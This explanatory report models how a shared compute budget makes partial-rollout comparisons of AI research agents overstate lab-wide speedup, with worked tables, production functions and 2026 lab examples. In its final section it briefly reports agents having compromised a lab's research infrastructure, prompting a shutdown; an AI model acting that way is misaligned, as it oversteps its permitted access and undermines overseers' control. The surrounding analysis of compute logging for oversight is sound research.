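# Partial rollout of AI tools and lab-wide research speedup under a shared compute budget

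## What a speedup on some teams measures, and what the whole lab gains

AI companies use their own models to do AI research, and a new research tool may reach some teams months before others. During this partial rollout, the remaining teams work without the tool or with a weaker one. Comparing the teams that have the tool (the treated teams) with those that don't (the control teams) seems like a way to measure how much the tool helps the lab.

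Suppose a lab has forty similar teams and gives ten of them AI agents, which are programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision. After three months, each of the ten produces four times as much as a control team, by whichever measure of research progress the lab trusts. Management concludes that the lab would move four times as fast if all forty teams had agents.

A fourfold gap between teams with agents and teams without them does not show that the whole lab would speed up fourfold if every team had agents. The forty teams share one pool of chips, and teams with agents have more experiments to run, so they use some chips that would otherwise have gone to teams without agents. The gap may therefore combine a speedup in the first group with a slowdown in the second, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two. Once all forty teams have agents, none can gain chips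 at the expense of teams without them.

The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR, an independent evaluator, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Public debate also uses the doubling figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

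### What teams in a lab share

Research at a frontier lab is a chain of steps that depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers designing an improvement, writing evaluations (tests of how well a model performs), building the infrastructure to try the idea at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merging what worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that running a large experiment takes work of its own, since researchers have to spread it over many machines and watch for signs of failure.

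Agents mainly add labour, and they can add a lot of it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A team controls its own labour, but much of the rest of the chain belongs to the lab.

Research compute is the computing capacity a lab uses for experiments, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) stresses that this compute is tightly linked to labour, because ideas are worth little until someone can test them and chips are worth little without ideas to test. Teams typically get their compute from a central budget. Fortune (2024), reporting on a dispute over compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety research group, described quarterly budgeting meetings and requests for extra "flex" capacity in between, some of which managers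 refused. Those arrangements are more than two years old and may have changed. But teams that share chips need some way to divide them, and the division can change quickly. When new security rules restricted work on one OpenAI model in August 2026, most of the freed capacity went to other models within a week.

Teams also share people's time. Someone outside a team often reviews its changes to common code, and specialist teams help when an experiment breaks. OpenAI reports that attendance at troubleshooting sessions held by several of its specialist teams fell in 2026, and that colleagues said agents were good at this kind of repair. One team stopped holding sessions and spent the time improving its systems. Those improvements may well help researchers who have never used an agent.

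Teams also share the core training run, which can absorb only a limited number of changes at once, and the lab's stock of code and findings. Unlike with the other shared resources, one team can use a finding without leaving less of it for the next.

### The gap, the spillover and the total

The treated share, *p*, is the fraction of teams that have the tools, which is one quarter in the example. A team's output depends on whether it has the tools. It also depends on *p*, because *p* affects how long the queue for chips is, how busy the reviewers are and how much useful work other teams produce. Statisticians use the term "interference" for this effect of one team's tools on another team's results.

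T(*p*) is the average monthly output of a treated team when the treated share is *p*, and C(*p*) is the average monthly output of a control team at that share. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (2024) bases its definitions on the same two variables, a unit's own treatment and the share of units treated around it.

The direct effect compares T(*p*) with C(*p*), where the treated share is the same and only the team's own tools differ. Management's fourfold gap is a direct effect at *p* = ¼. The spillover effect, also called the indirect effect in the statistical literature, compares teams with the same tools at different treated shares. For example, comparing C(¼) with C(0) shows how ten teams' agents affected a team that has none. In the total effect, both the team's tools and the treated share differ. Its widest version compares T(1) with C(0). The ratio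 of T(1) to C(0) is the lab-wide speedup, which is the lab's total research progress per month with every team using the tools divided by the same total with no team using them.

Statisticians usually state these effects as differences, and then they add up. Speedups are ratios, so the pieces multiply:

T(1) / C(0) = [T(*p*) / C(*p*)] × [C(*p*) / C(0)] × [T(1) / T(*p*)]

The formula holds by cancellation, regardless of how labs work. T(*p*)/C(*p*) is the gap measured in a partial rollout. C(*p*)/C(0) is the change in control teams caused by other teams' tools, and T(1)/T(*p*) is the change in the ten early teams when the other thirty also get the tools. Reading the gap as the lab-wide speedup assumes that the last two terms multiply to one.

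Three imaginary labs, with invented figures, illustrate the range of cases that assumption covers. A team's output is set to 1 when no team has agents, and lab totals are relative to the total without agents.

| | No interference | Teams compete for chips | Teams build on one another's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team at *p* = ¼ | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Treated team at *p* = ¼ | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
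| Gap between them | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lab total at *p* = ¼ | 1.75 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Lab-wide speedup (*p* = 1) | 4.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |

All three managements see the same gap between treated and control teams. In the lab where teams compete for chips, the ten treated teams have gained the output of 22 ordinary teams and the thirty control teams have lost the output of six, so the whole lab runs 40% faster during the rollout. When every team has the agents, the lab runs at about twice its old pace, half of what management expected.

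Telling these labs apart requires at least C(0), the output of a team in a lab where nobody has agents. Output before the rollout is an imperfect estimate of C(0) because other things change in the meantime. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter rose along with use of Codex, its coding agent, and reached a record in August 2026. It added that its available compute had also grown significantly. A before-and-after comparison would attribute some of the effect of that added compute to the agents. Even a perfect measurement of C(0) would leave T(1) unknown, because nobody can observe a fully equipped lab while three quarters of its teams are still waiting for the tools.

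Checking that the control teams came to no harm is too weak a test of whether a pilot's speedup would hold across the lab. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Its running example is Keheala, a programme for tuberculosis patients in Kenya that sends reminders by phone and has a human supporter contact patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. Patients in the control group get no supporter, so a longer queue for supporters doesn't affect them. In the paper's model, the benefit per treated patient nevertheless shrinks as more patients enrol, if the number of supporters stays fixed and enrolment has passed a certain threshold. In the notation above, C(*p*)/C(0) is exactly one and T(1)/T(*p*) is below one. A lab where a small staff supports only the agent-using teams could be in the same position,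 with a pilot that accurately measures the speedup at its own scale but overstates the speedup at full rollout.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, mentioned a fourfold productivity uplift, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that outsiders could not tell what this meant. On one clear reading, the company does as well with AI as it would without AI if every employee worked four times faster at everything, from coding to meetings. This multiplier is the researcher uplift, *s*, and it describes labour before any limit on compute is taken into account. A fourfold uplift in this sense is a much stronger claim than that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, since people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. It is also stronger than the claim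 that the tools are as good as a staff four times the size. Even on this strong reading, Redwood Research's rough guess is that an uplift of four would speed up research progress by a factor of about 2.15, because the compute for experiments would not have grown with the labour.

A lab could have a researcher uplift of four, an output gap of four or a lab-wide speedup of four without having the other two.

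### The assumption behind an ordinary trial

Management's reasoning would be sound in many medical trials. One patient's blood-pressure pill doesn't change another patient's blood pressure, so the effect on half the patients is a good guide to the effect on all of them. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) describes the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) as the condition that one individual's treatment status does not affect anyone else's outcomes. Fuller statements of SUTVA also require that the treatment be the same for everyone who gets it, and a lab with several versions of its agents might fail that requirement too. Without interference, the spillover effect is zero and the total effect equals the direct effect (*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, 2020), so every column of the table would look like the first.

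A shared compute budget violates the assumption that giving agents to one team doesn't affect the others. Whether team A has agents affects how many chips team B gets, and whether team B's experiments finish this week or next.

Choosing the ten teams by lot would not help with this. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, which prevents management from giving the agents to its best teams and then crediting the agents with the teams' talent. It does not stop one group from affecting the other afterwards. Munro and colleagues show that in a large market a standard randomised trial gives a good estimate of the direct effect, which is the difference between treated and control participants at the prices that prevail during the trial. It would be a mistake to read that estimate as a forecast for a lab where everybody has the tools.

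Some studies of AI tools can avoid the problem by keeping their subjects apart. Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone on set research tasks. If each participant has a separate task and a machine to run it on, one participant's agent doesn't take resources from another participant. Such a trial can isolate the tools' effect on the person using them. But because it leaves out the queues, reviewers and shared code, it cannot measure how these respond when forty teams speed up at once.

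When subjects cannot be kept apart, statisticians often make the weaker assumption that people may affect others in their own group, such as a village or a school, but not people in other groups. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) credits this assumption to Sobel (2006). Under this assumption, researchers can treat many people in some villages and few or none in others, and compare the villages. But *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) notes that a measured total effect matches the effect of treating everyone rather than no one only under further conditions on how interference works. A lab with one pool of chips is in a worse position than any of these studies, because the whole lab is one group and there is no second group to compare it with.

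### Partial and general equilibrium

Economists describe the same difficulty as the difference between partial and general equilibrium effects. A partial equilibrium effect is the effect of a change on those who receive it while everything around them stays the same, such as the better view one person gets by standing up at a seated concert. A general equilibrium effect is the effect once everyone has the change and everything that responds to it has adjusted. If the whole audience stands, hardly anyone sees better than before, and everyone is less comfortable. In a lab, the things that respond are queues, budgets and reviewers' workloads, along with internal prices if the lab charges its teams for compute.

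The concert is an extreme case, since standing up doesn't improve the audience's total view. Agents do add to a lab's total output, because they write code that nobody would otherwise have had time to write. A fully equipped lab can therefore be considerably faster than an unequipped one, even if the difference is well below the gap its pilot showed between teams with and without agents.

How far the lab-wide gain falls short of the measured speedup depends on quantities that a lab can try to estimate. In the market that Munro and colleagues model, the spillover effect is a product of three terms: how much the treatment changes demand for scarce goods, how far prices must move to balance supply and demand again, and how much people's outcomes depend on those prices. A lab may ration chips by queue or quota instead of price. The terms then become how many more experiments a team with agents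 wants to run, how much longer that makes the wait, and how much a longer wait reduces research output. If any of these is close to zero, so is the interference through compute. The interference is therefore small in a lab with idle chips, or in one where the teams with agents write software that needs few experiments.

The direct and spillover effects together give only a first-order approximation to the effect of treating everyone, because they describe the slope at the current treated share. Munro and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Hu and others. If the agents are strong enough to quadruple a team's output, the slope at a treated share of one quarter may poorly predict the lab's output under a full rollout (*p* = 1).

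Comparing teams with and without the tools can also understate the tools' benefit. Much of the statistical work on interference comes from the study of infectious disease, where vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours. The unvaccinated do better than they would in a town without the vaccine, so comparing the two groups makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. The same thing happens in a lab when treated teams improve shared infrastructure or share findings that save the control teams time. The comparison can also understate the benefit when treated teams have to wait for people who lack the tools. If ten teams with the tools send their code to thirty teams without them for review, the measured gap will be modest, and the ten may speed up further once their reviewers have the tools too.

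Both kinds of interference can be present in one lab and mask each other. Suppose control teams lose a fifth of their experiments to the queue but make up the loss with better code from the treated teams. Their output stays level throughout the rollout, so anyone looking for interference would find none. But as *p* rises, the two effects may grow at different rates. If forty teams want to run four times as many experiments, demand could exceed what the chips can handle long before the shared code improves enough to compensate.

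The size of the general equilibrium effect also depends on how long the lab has had to adjust. A queue lengthens within days, while a quarterly compute budget doesn't change until the next meeting. Over a longer period the lab can buy more chips, and Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. Anyone forecasting a lab-wide speedup therefore needs to state whether the lab keeps its old stock of chips or buys more in response to the tools.

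## Calculating the effect when teams draw on one fixed compute budget

In the imaginary lab where teams competed for chips, the gap between treated and control teams was 4, but the lab-wide speedup was only 2.1. A simple model gives nearly the same figures. It uses a formula for how much a team gets done with its labour and compute, and a rule for dividing the lab's chips among teams. The rule affects what a trial will measure more than the formula does.

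### A formula for one team's output

Economists use the term "production function" for a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The inputs here are a team's labour and the research compute it gets. Agents multiply the labour by the researcher uplift, *s*, and leave the compute alone:

team output = (*s* × labour)^0.55 × compute^0.45

Every team has one unit of labour and, before the rollout, one unit of compute, so a team without agents produces 1. Doubling its labour alone raises its output to 1.46. Doubling its compute alone raises it to 1.37, and doubling both raises it to exactly 2, because the exponents add up to one.

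This formula, with a fixed exponent on each input, is a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He reasons that if everyone at a company worked four times as fast and the compute for experiments also grew fourfold, research would go four times as fast. Economists call this property constant returns to scale, and it is why the exponents sum to one. His reasoning ignores the fact that running more experiments side by side is worth somewhat less than getting each result sooner.

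Constant returns don't determine how to split that total between labour and compute. The split of 0.55 and 0.45 is Greenblatt's judgement rather than a measurement. Greenblatt limits it to changes of less than about thirtyfold in either input, and also considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. Across that range, an uplift of four gives a fully equipped lab a speedup of between 1.52 and 2.64.

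Greenblatt also has a reason for preferring Cobb-Douglas to formulas in which a compute shortage soon caps progress. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with as much compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a lab with a huge staff of very fast automated researchers to make much more. It would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly the level labs have now.

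This is a decent argument against a ceiling just above the current pace, but it doesn't support any particular exponent. It is weaker if useful experiments must grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume this in one version of their model, which counts the experiments a lab can run at close to frontier size instead of its raw compute. In that version, a lab can buy far more chips each year and still be short of experiments.

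Spending offers a rough check on the exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab minimises the cost of its research, each input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more of that input. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that percentage is the exponent. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. A labour exponent of one third would put the speedup from a fourfold uplift at 1.59. But the cost of training models differs from spending on research, and labs may not minimise costs, so the estimate is little more than a reason to take the lower half of Greenblatt's range seriously.

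### Rule A: equal quotas

Suppose the lab has 7,000 research chips for its forty teams. Under Rule A, every team has a quota of 175 chips and cannot use anyone else's.

Ten teams get agents with an uplift of four. Each still has 175 chips, so its output rises to 4^0.55, or 2.14. The control teams keep the same number of chips and still produce 1, so the measured gap is 2.14. When the other thirty teams get agents, they also produce 2.14 with their 175 chips, so the lab-wide speedup is 2.14.

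In general, both the gap and the lab-wide speedup equal *s*^0.55. The trial gives the right answer because treated teams are as short of chips during it as they will be afterwards. Extrapolating the lab's total output also works. Treating a quarter of the teams raises the total from 1 to 1.29, and multiplying that gain by four brings it to 2.14.

The 2.14 already reflects the limit on chips. An analyst who mistakes it for the researcher uplift and raises it to the power 0.55 will correct for compute twice and forecast a speedup of 1.52.

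### Rule B: compute follows the work

Under Rule B, chips go wherever they add most to the lab's output. With equal quotas, one more chip adds 2.14 times as much in a treated team as in a control team, so moving chips to the treated teams raises output. As those teams gain chips, each extra one adds less, and moving more stops raising output when a treated team has four times as many chips as a control team. The ten treated teams then have 400 chips each, which together is 57% of the compute, and the thirty control teams have 100 each.

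The same division can come about without a manager. If the lab runs a common queue that treats every job alike, a team whose agents let it prepare experiments four times as fast submits four times as many jobs and gets four times the compute. Economic models of AI research often assume that someone allocates resources to maximise total research output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, assumes that a developer allocates labour and compute this way, although the compute in that model runs AI workers, not experiments.

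Each control team now works with 100/175 of its old compute, so its output falls to 0.78. Each treated team has four times the effective labour and 400/175 of its old compute, so its output rises to 3.11, which is 4.0 times that of a control team.

The lab as a whole has gained much less. A quarter of its teams produce 3.11 each and the other three quarters produce 0.78 each, which averages 1.36. After full rollout, every team has 175 chips again and produces 2.14. In general, the lab's total under Rule B is (1 − *p* + *ps*)^0.55, where *p* is the treated share.

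The formula that split the lab-wide speedup into three ratios shows where the difference between 4.0 and 2.14 goes:

4.0 × 0.777 × 0.689 = 2.14

The factor of 0.777 reflects the slowdown in the control teams. The factor of 0.689 reflects what the ten early teams lose when the other thirty get agents and take their chips back. This is the larger correction. A careful lab might notice that its control teams had slowed down and instead compare the treated teams with their own output before the rollout. Its speedup estimate would then be 3.11, which is still 45% too high.

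The table gives the results for other treated shares. The last column extrapolates the lab's total linearly, on the assumption that each additional team adds as much as the average team so far.

| Treated share | Control team | Treated team | Gap | Lab total | Straight-line forecast for full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 3.55 | 4.0 | 1.16 | 2.55 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 3.11 | 4.0 | 1.36 | 2.44 |
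| 50% | 0.66 | 2.65 | 4.0 | 1.66 | 2.31 |
| 75% | 0.59 | 2.35 | 4.0 | 1.91 | 2.22 |
| 100% | none left | 2.14 | none | 2.14 | 2.14 |

The gap stays at 4.0 throughout the rollout, so watching it gives no warning. The lab's total is a better guide, but extrapolating from even a perfect measurement of it gives a forecast that is too high, because the first teams to get agents can draw chips from many slower teams and the last teams have none to draw from. At a treated share of one quarter, the gain is 0.36, and multiplying it by four implies a speedup of 2.44. The error is largest for the smallest pilots, where the forecast approaches 2.65.

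Rule B is still the better way to run the lab during the rollout, because it yields a total of 1.36, against 1.29 under equal quotas. Reserving compute for a pilot to enforce Rule A lowers the lab's output by about 5% while the pilot lasts, which gives a manager under pressure to deliver this quarter a real reason not to do it.

The gap of 4.0 still accurately measures the researcher uplift, and an analyst who knows that compute followed the work can convert it into a lab-wide speedup by raising it to the power 0.55. The conversion makes a large difference near any threshold set at a doubling, because a measured gap of 2 becomes a speedup of only 1.46. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses Greenblatt's exponents to calculate that doubling research speed takes an uplift of 3.52, so a pilot under Rule B would have to show a gap of about 3.5 to indicate a doubling.

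Real labs probably fall between the two rules, or beyond them. If a treated team gets *r* times the compute of a control team, the gap is *s*^0.55 × *r*^0.45. Since the lab-wide speedup is *s*^0.55, this rearranges into a correction that needs only the measured gap and the lab's records of who used which chips:

lab-wide speedup = gap / *r*^0.45

When the gap is 4.0 and all teams have equal compute, the lab-wide speedup is also 4.0. If treated teams have four times the compute of control teams, the same gap corresponds to a lab-wide speedup of only 2.14. The compute ratio can also exceed the uplift, for instance if agents can easily launch many marginal experiments. If treated teams with an uplift of four take eight times the compute of control teams, the gap widens to 5.5, but the lab's total at a treated share of one quarter drops slightly to 1.34 because the extra compute would be more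 productive on control teams.

### The gap does not depend on the formula

The 4.0 does not depend on the Cobb-Douglas formula. Under Rule B, the gap equals *s* for any production function with constant returns to scale, as long as each extra unit of compute adds less to a team's output than the one before.

With constant returns, the value of one more chip to a team depends only on how many chips the team has per unit of effective labour. A team with four times the labour and four times the chips is just as short of chips as the original team. If chips go where they add most, one more chip must add the same amount in every team, and so every team must have the same number of chips per unit of effective labour. A treated team has *s* times the effective labour of a control team and therefore gets *s* times the chips. Constant returns then imply that it produces *s* times as much:

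F(*s*, *s* × compute) = *s* × F(1, compute)

F is the production function, and "compute" is the amount a control team gets. The exponents no longer appear, but they still determine how fast the fully equipped lab will be. A trial under Rule B therefore gives no information about that speed, which is the main thing its readers want to know. More teams or a longer trial would only measure *s* more precisely.

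### When compute is hard to replace

A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling. With enough uplift, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can go as fast as it likes. This is a strong claim about how well careful thought can replace experiments, and the usual way to relax it is a constant-elasticity (CES) function:

team output = [0.55 × (*s* × labour)^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Kwa's examples are left and right shoes, where more of one is worth little without more of the other, and butter and margarine, where either will do. In a Cobb-Douglas function, σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the two functions give nearly the same results for small changes from the starting point, so a small pilot of a weak tool could hardly distinguish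 them. The results diverge as the uplift grows.

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and a lab where every team has an uplift of four speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.55/4 + 0.45), or 1.70. An infinite uplift would remove the first term, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/0.45, or 2.22. This limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. For a function with equal weights, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds a limit of 2 when σ is 0.5 but 32 when σ is about 0.83.

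The formula for σ = 0.5 is the same as Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl set out in the 1960s to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. If a fraction *f* of a job can run *s* times as fast and the rest cannot, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). Suppose people on a 100-hour research project work for 55 hours and wait for experiments for the other 45. Agents with an uplift of four cut the 55 hours to 13.75. The wait is unchanged, so the project takes 58.75 hours, a speedup of 1.70.

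Amdahl's law treats the wait as fixed, but in a pilot under Rule B it isn't. If the wait shrinks in proportion to the chips a team has, a treated team's 400 chips cut it from 45 hours to about 20, and the project takes 33 hours in all. A control team with 100 chips waits 79 hours and takes 134 in all. The treated team is again four times as fast. It temporarily exceeds the speedup that Amdahl's law allows with a fixed wait, because thirty other teams are waiting longer. Once all the teams have agents, each waits 45 hours again.

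The next table compares formulas, all with an uplift of 4 and 25% of the teams treated under Rule B. It includes elasticities of zero and 2.58 because Whitfill and Wu, using lab data, estimated about zero when they counted frontier-sized experiments and about 2.58 when they counted raw compute.

| Production function | Gap | Lab total at *p* = ¼ | Straight-line forecast | Actual speedup at full rollout |
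|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.48 | 2.92 | 2.64 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | 4.0 | 1.36 | 2.44 | 2.14 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.18 | 1.73 | 1.52 |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 2.57 | 2.46 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.31 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| No substitution, σ = 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With σ = 0.5, the straight-line forecast of 2.23 is slightly above the ceiling of 2.22, so the lab could not reach the forecast speed with any tool. In the last row, labour and compute cannot replace each other at all and the lab starts with them in balance, so faster researchers add nothing to its output. If chips go to whoever submits more jobs, the treated teams still produce four times as much as the control teams, but only because they take over work that the control teams would have done.

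The elasticity matters less when the uplift is small. For an uplift of 1.5, Cobb-Douglas with the standard exponents gives a lab-wide speedup of 1.25 and the CES function with σ = 0.5 gives 1.22, a difference that no realistic trial would detect. For an uplift of ten, they give 3.55 and 1.98.

### The compute that agents use

The calculation so far has left out the compute that the agents use. They run on chips, some of which could otherwise run experiments, so Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs.

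If agents take 20% of research compute at full rollout, each of the forty teams has 140 chips for experiments instead of 175. The lab-wide speedup falls from 2.14 to 2.14 × 0.8^0.45, or about 1.94. This 10% loss may be tolerable, since the lab is still almost twice as fast as it was without agents. By the same formula, agents would have to take about 82% of research compute to cancel the speedup entirely. The loss is larger if compute is harder to replace. With σ = 0.5, the speedup falls from 1.70 to 1.43.

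The 20% is an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research spending labs devote to running agents, and they guess that the share is still small next to labour and experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, but it must have been 1% or less at the start of that period, since it cannot exceed 100%. Use is also very uneven. By mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of agent compute a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A pilot of enthusiasts could therefore have a quite different compute bill from the lab average.

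Whether a trial's result reflects the compute used by agents depends on whose chips they run on. Under equal quotas, a lab can run each team's agents on that team's own 175 chips. The treated teams then have 140 chips left for experiments, the measured gap is 1.94, and the forecast is right. Many labs might find it simpler to run the agents on a common pool, which would reduce the chips available to treated and control teams alike, so the effect would cancel out of the comparison. Under Rule B with a common pool, the gap is still 4.0.

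The lab's total reflects the compute that agents use, but only the amount used so far. If forty teams with agents would use 20% of research compute, ten use 5%. The lab's total during the pilot is then 1.33, and a straight-line forecast from it gives 2.32, about 20% above the true 1.94. The same method overshot by 14% when the agents' own compute was left out.

### Changing the assumptions

The results depend on three assumptions: total output is the sum of the teams' outputs, returns to scale are constant, and the total stock of research compute is fixed.

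Adding up outputs treats one team's gain as a full replacement for another team's loss. This is reasonable if the teams work on separate improvements of similar value, but not if they depend on one another. Suppose the lab's progress is the geometric mean of its teams' outputs, so that halving one team's output cancels the benefit of doubling another's. If the chips still go to whoever submits more jobs, the lab moves at only 1.10 times its old pace when a quarter of the teams are treated. A straight-line forecast from that result predicts 1.40 at full rollout, far below the 2.14 that full rollout yields. In the extreme case where the lab moves only as fast as its slowest team, the pilot slows the lab to 0.78 of its old pace. A manager who understood that the teams depend on one another would send chips to the control teams instead. The gap between treated and control teams would then shrink,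 possibly below the lab-wide speedup.

Returns to scale may not be constant within a team or across the lab, but only a departure within a team changes the measured gap. Suppose that doubling both a team's effective labour and its compute raises its output by only 74%, which corresponds to raising the Cobb-Douglas formula to the power 0.8. Extra chips then do less for a fast team, so under Rule B a treated team gets only 2.6 times the chips of a control team. The measured gap is also 2.6, while full rollout speeds up the lab by a factor of 1.84. The gap still overstates the lab-wide speedup, but by less than under constant returns. If returns are increasing instead, with a power of 1.2, the gap is 7.3 and the lab-wide speedup is 2.5.

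Diminishing returns across the lab are easier to miss. Whitfill and Wu allow for a penalty when many people work in parallel, by raising the whole lab's research effort to a power of at most one. Two teams may find the same improvement, or solve problems that only one of them needed to solve. If that power is 0.8, the lab-wide speedup from full rollout is 1.84, the same as in the previous case, but each team's own output is unaffected, so the measured gap remains 4.0. Cunningham and colleagues keep constant returns for research effort and put any diminishing returns into the next step, from effort to better algorithms. This is legitimate, but it means that a speedup in research effort must be converted to get the speedup in AI progress. Assuming that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, Greenblatt converts a research speedup of about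 2.15 into a speedup of 1.75 in AI progress overall.

The fixed total has the largest effect of the three. If the lab gave every team four times the compute along with the agents, all forty teams could reach the 4.0 that the pilot measured, as management forecast. With twice the compute, a fully equipped Cobb-Douglas lab would produce 2.93 times its old output. Doubling the compute without agents would raise output to 1.37 times the old level, so the agents' contribution is 2.93 / 1.37 = 2.14, the same as under the fixed budget, because extra compute doesn't change their contribution in a Cobb-Douglas lab. In a lab with σ = 0.5, extra compute also makes the agents more useful, and doubling it raises their contribution from 1.70 to about 2.14 (the match with the Cobb-Douglas figure is a coincidence).

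Total compute can also grow during the pilot. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. If research compute grows at that rate, the added chips alone would raise the lab's output by about 13% by the end of a three-month pilot, compared with the 36% that the agents contribute under Rule B.

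## Finding out how compute moves inside a lab and whether the budget is fixed

To correct a measured gap for unequal compute, an assessor needs to know how many chips the treated teams used for every chip the control teams used. The assessor also needs to know how fast chips can move between teams, because a ratio measured in the first week of a pilot may be badly out of date by the last. The third thing to establish is whether the lab will buy more compute because of the tools. A lab can look up how it divided its chips and how quickly the division changed, but forecasting the budget is harder.

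### Who used which chips

Cluster scheduling software usually records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed log for checking that AI companies keep to an agreed slowdown. It would record each research job's owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. It would also link the job to the agent that launched it and to any further jobs or agents it started.

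With such a log and a list of the teams that have agents, an analyst can correct the measured gap for differences in compute. Suppose the ten treated teams in the forty-team lab used half of the lab's 7,000 chips during the pilot, and the thirty control teams used the other half. That is 350 chips per treated team and about 117 per control team, a ratio of 3. A measured gap of 4.0 then implies a lab-wide speedup of 4.0 / 3^0.45, or 2.44, whereas an analyst who assumed equal quotas would have forecast 4.0.

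The calculation is right only if the teams had equal compute before the pilot. If the treated teams already had twice as many chips, part of the output gap existed before they got the agents, and the analyst should use the changes in the output gap and the compute ratio. Chips of different generations also need a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

Idle chips matter too, because treated teams can use them without slowing anyone down. Dean and Larsen count these chips separately and include spares and racks not yet in use. In an invented example, they put them at 7% of compute, which would be 490 chips in the forty-team lab. When chips go wherever they add most, the ten treated teams want 2,250 more chips than their old quotas allowed, so they would quickly use up the idle ones.

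Outsiders have much less information. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they split compute by purpose, perhaps every two weeks, with categories such as serving customers and research that improves capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures for public tracking. A split by purpose can show whether research compute is growing, but the correction for a pilot requires a split by team.

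Many public estimates don't separate research from other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* combines research, training and inference (running finished models) in its estimates for five developers. For Google and Meta, even the boundary of the lab is unclear. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems. A company's total chip count could therefore be a very inaccurate estimate of its research compute.

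### OpenAI's reallocation in August 2026

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of compute moving between uses. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, fell sharply while teams reworked their jobs to fit the new environment.

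The next restriction affected a single class of models. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI required staff to run it in higher-security environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

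These percentages also imply that the other classes initially had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra, if a 17.2% rise in their chips equals 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's. For every 1,000 chips initially in these workloads, Astra-class work went from about 255 to 104 and other work from about 745 to 873, so the total fell by only about 2%.

This is good evidence that a lab can put research compute to a new use within a week. A three-month pilot is plenty of time for compute to move to where the work is, unless the lab enforces quotas. OpenAI similarly concludes that compute remains valuable under new controls and moves to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* accepts this but adds that the figures come from one company that wanted its restriction to work.

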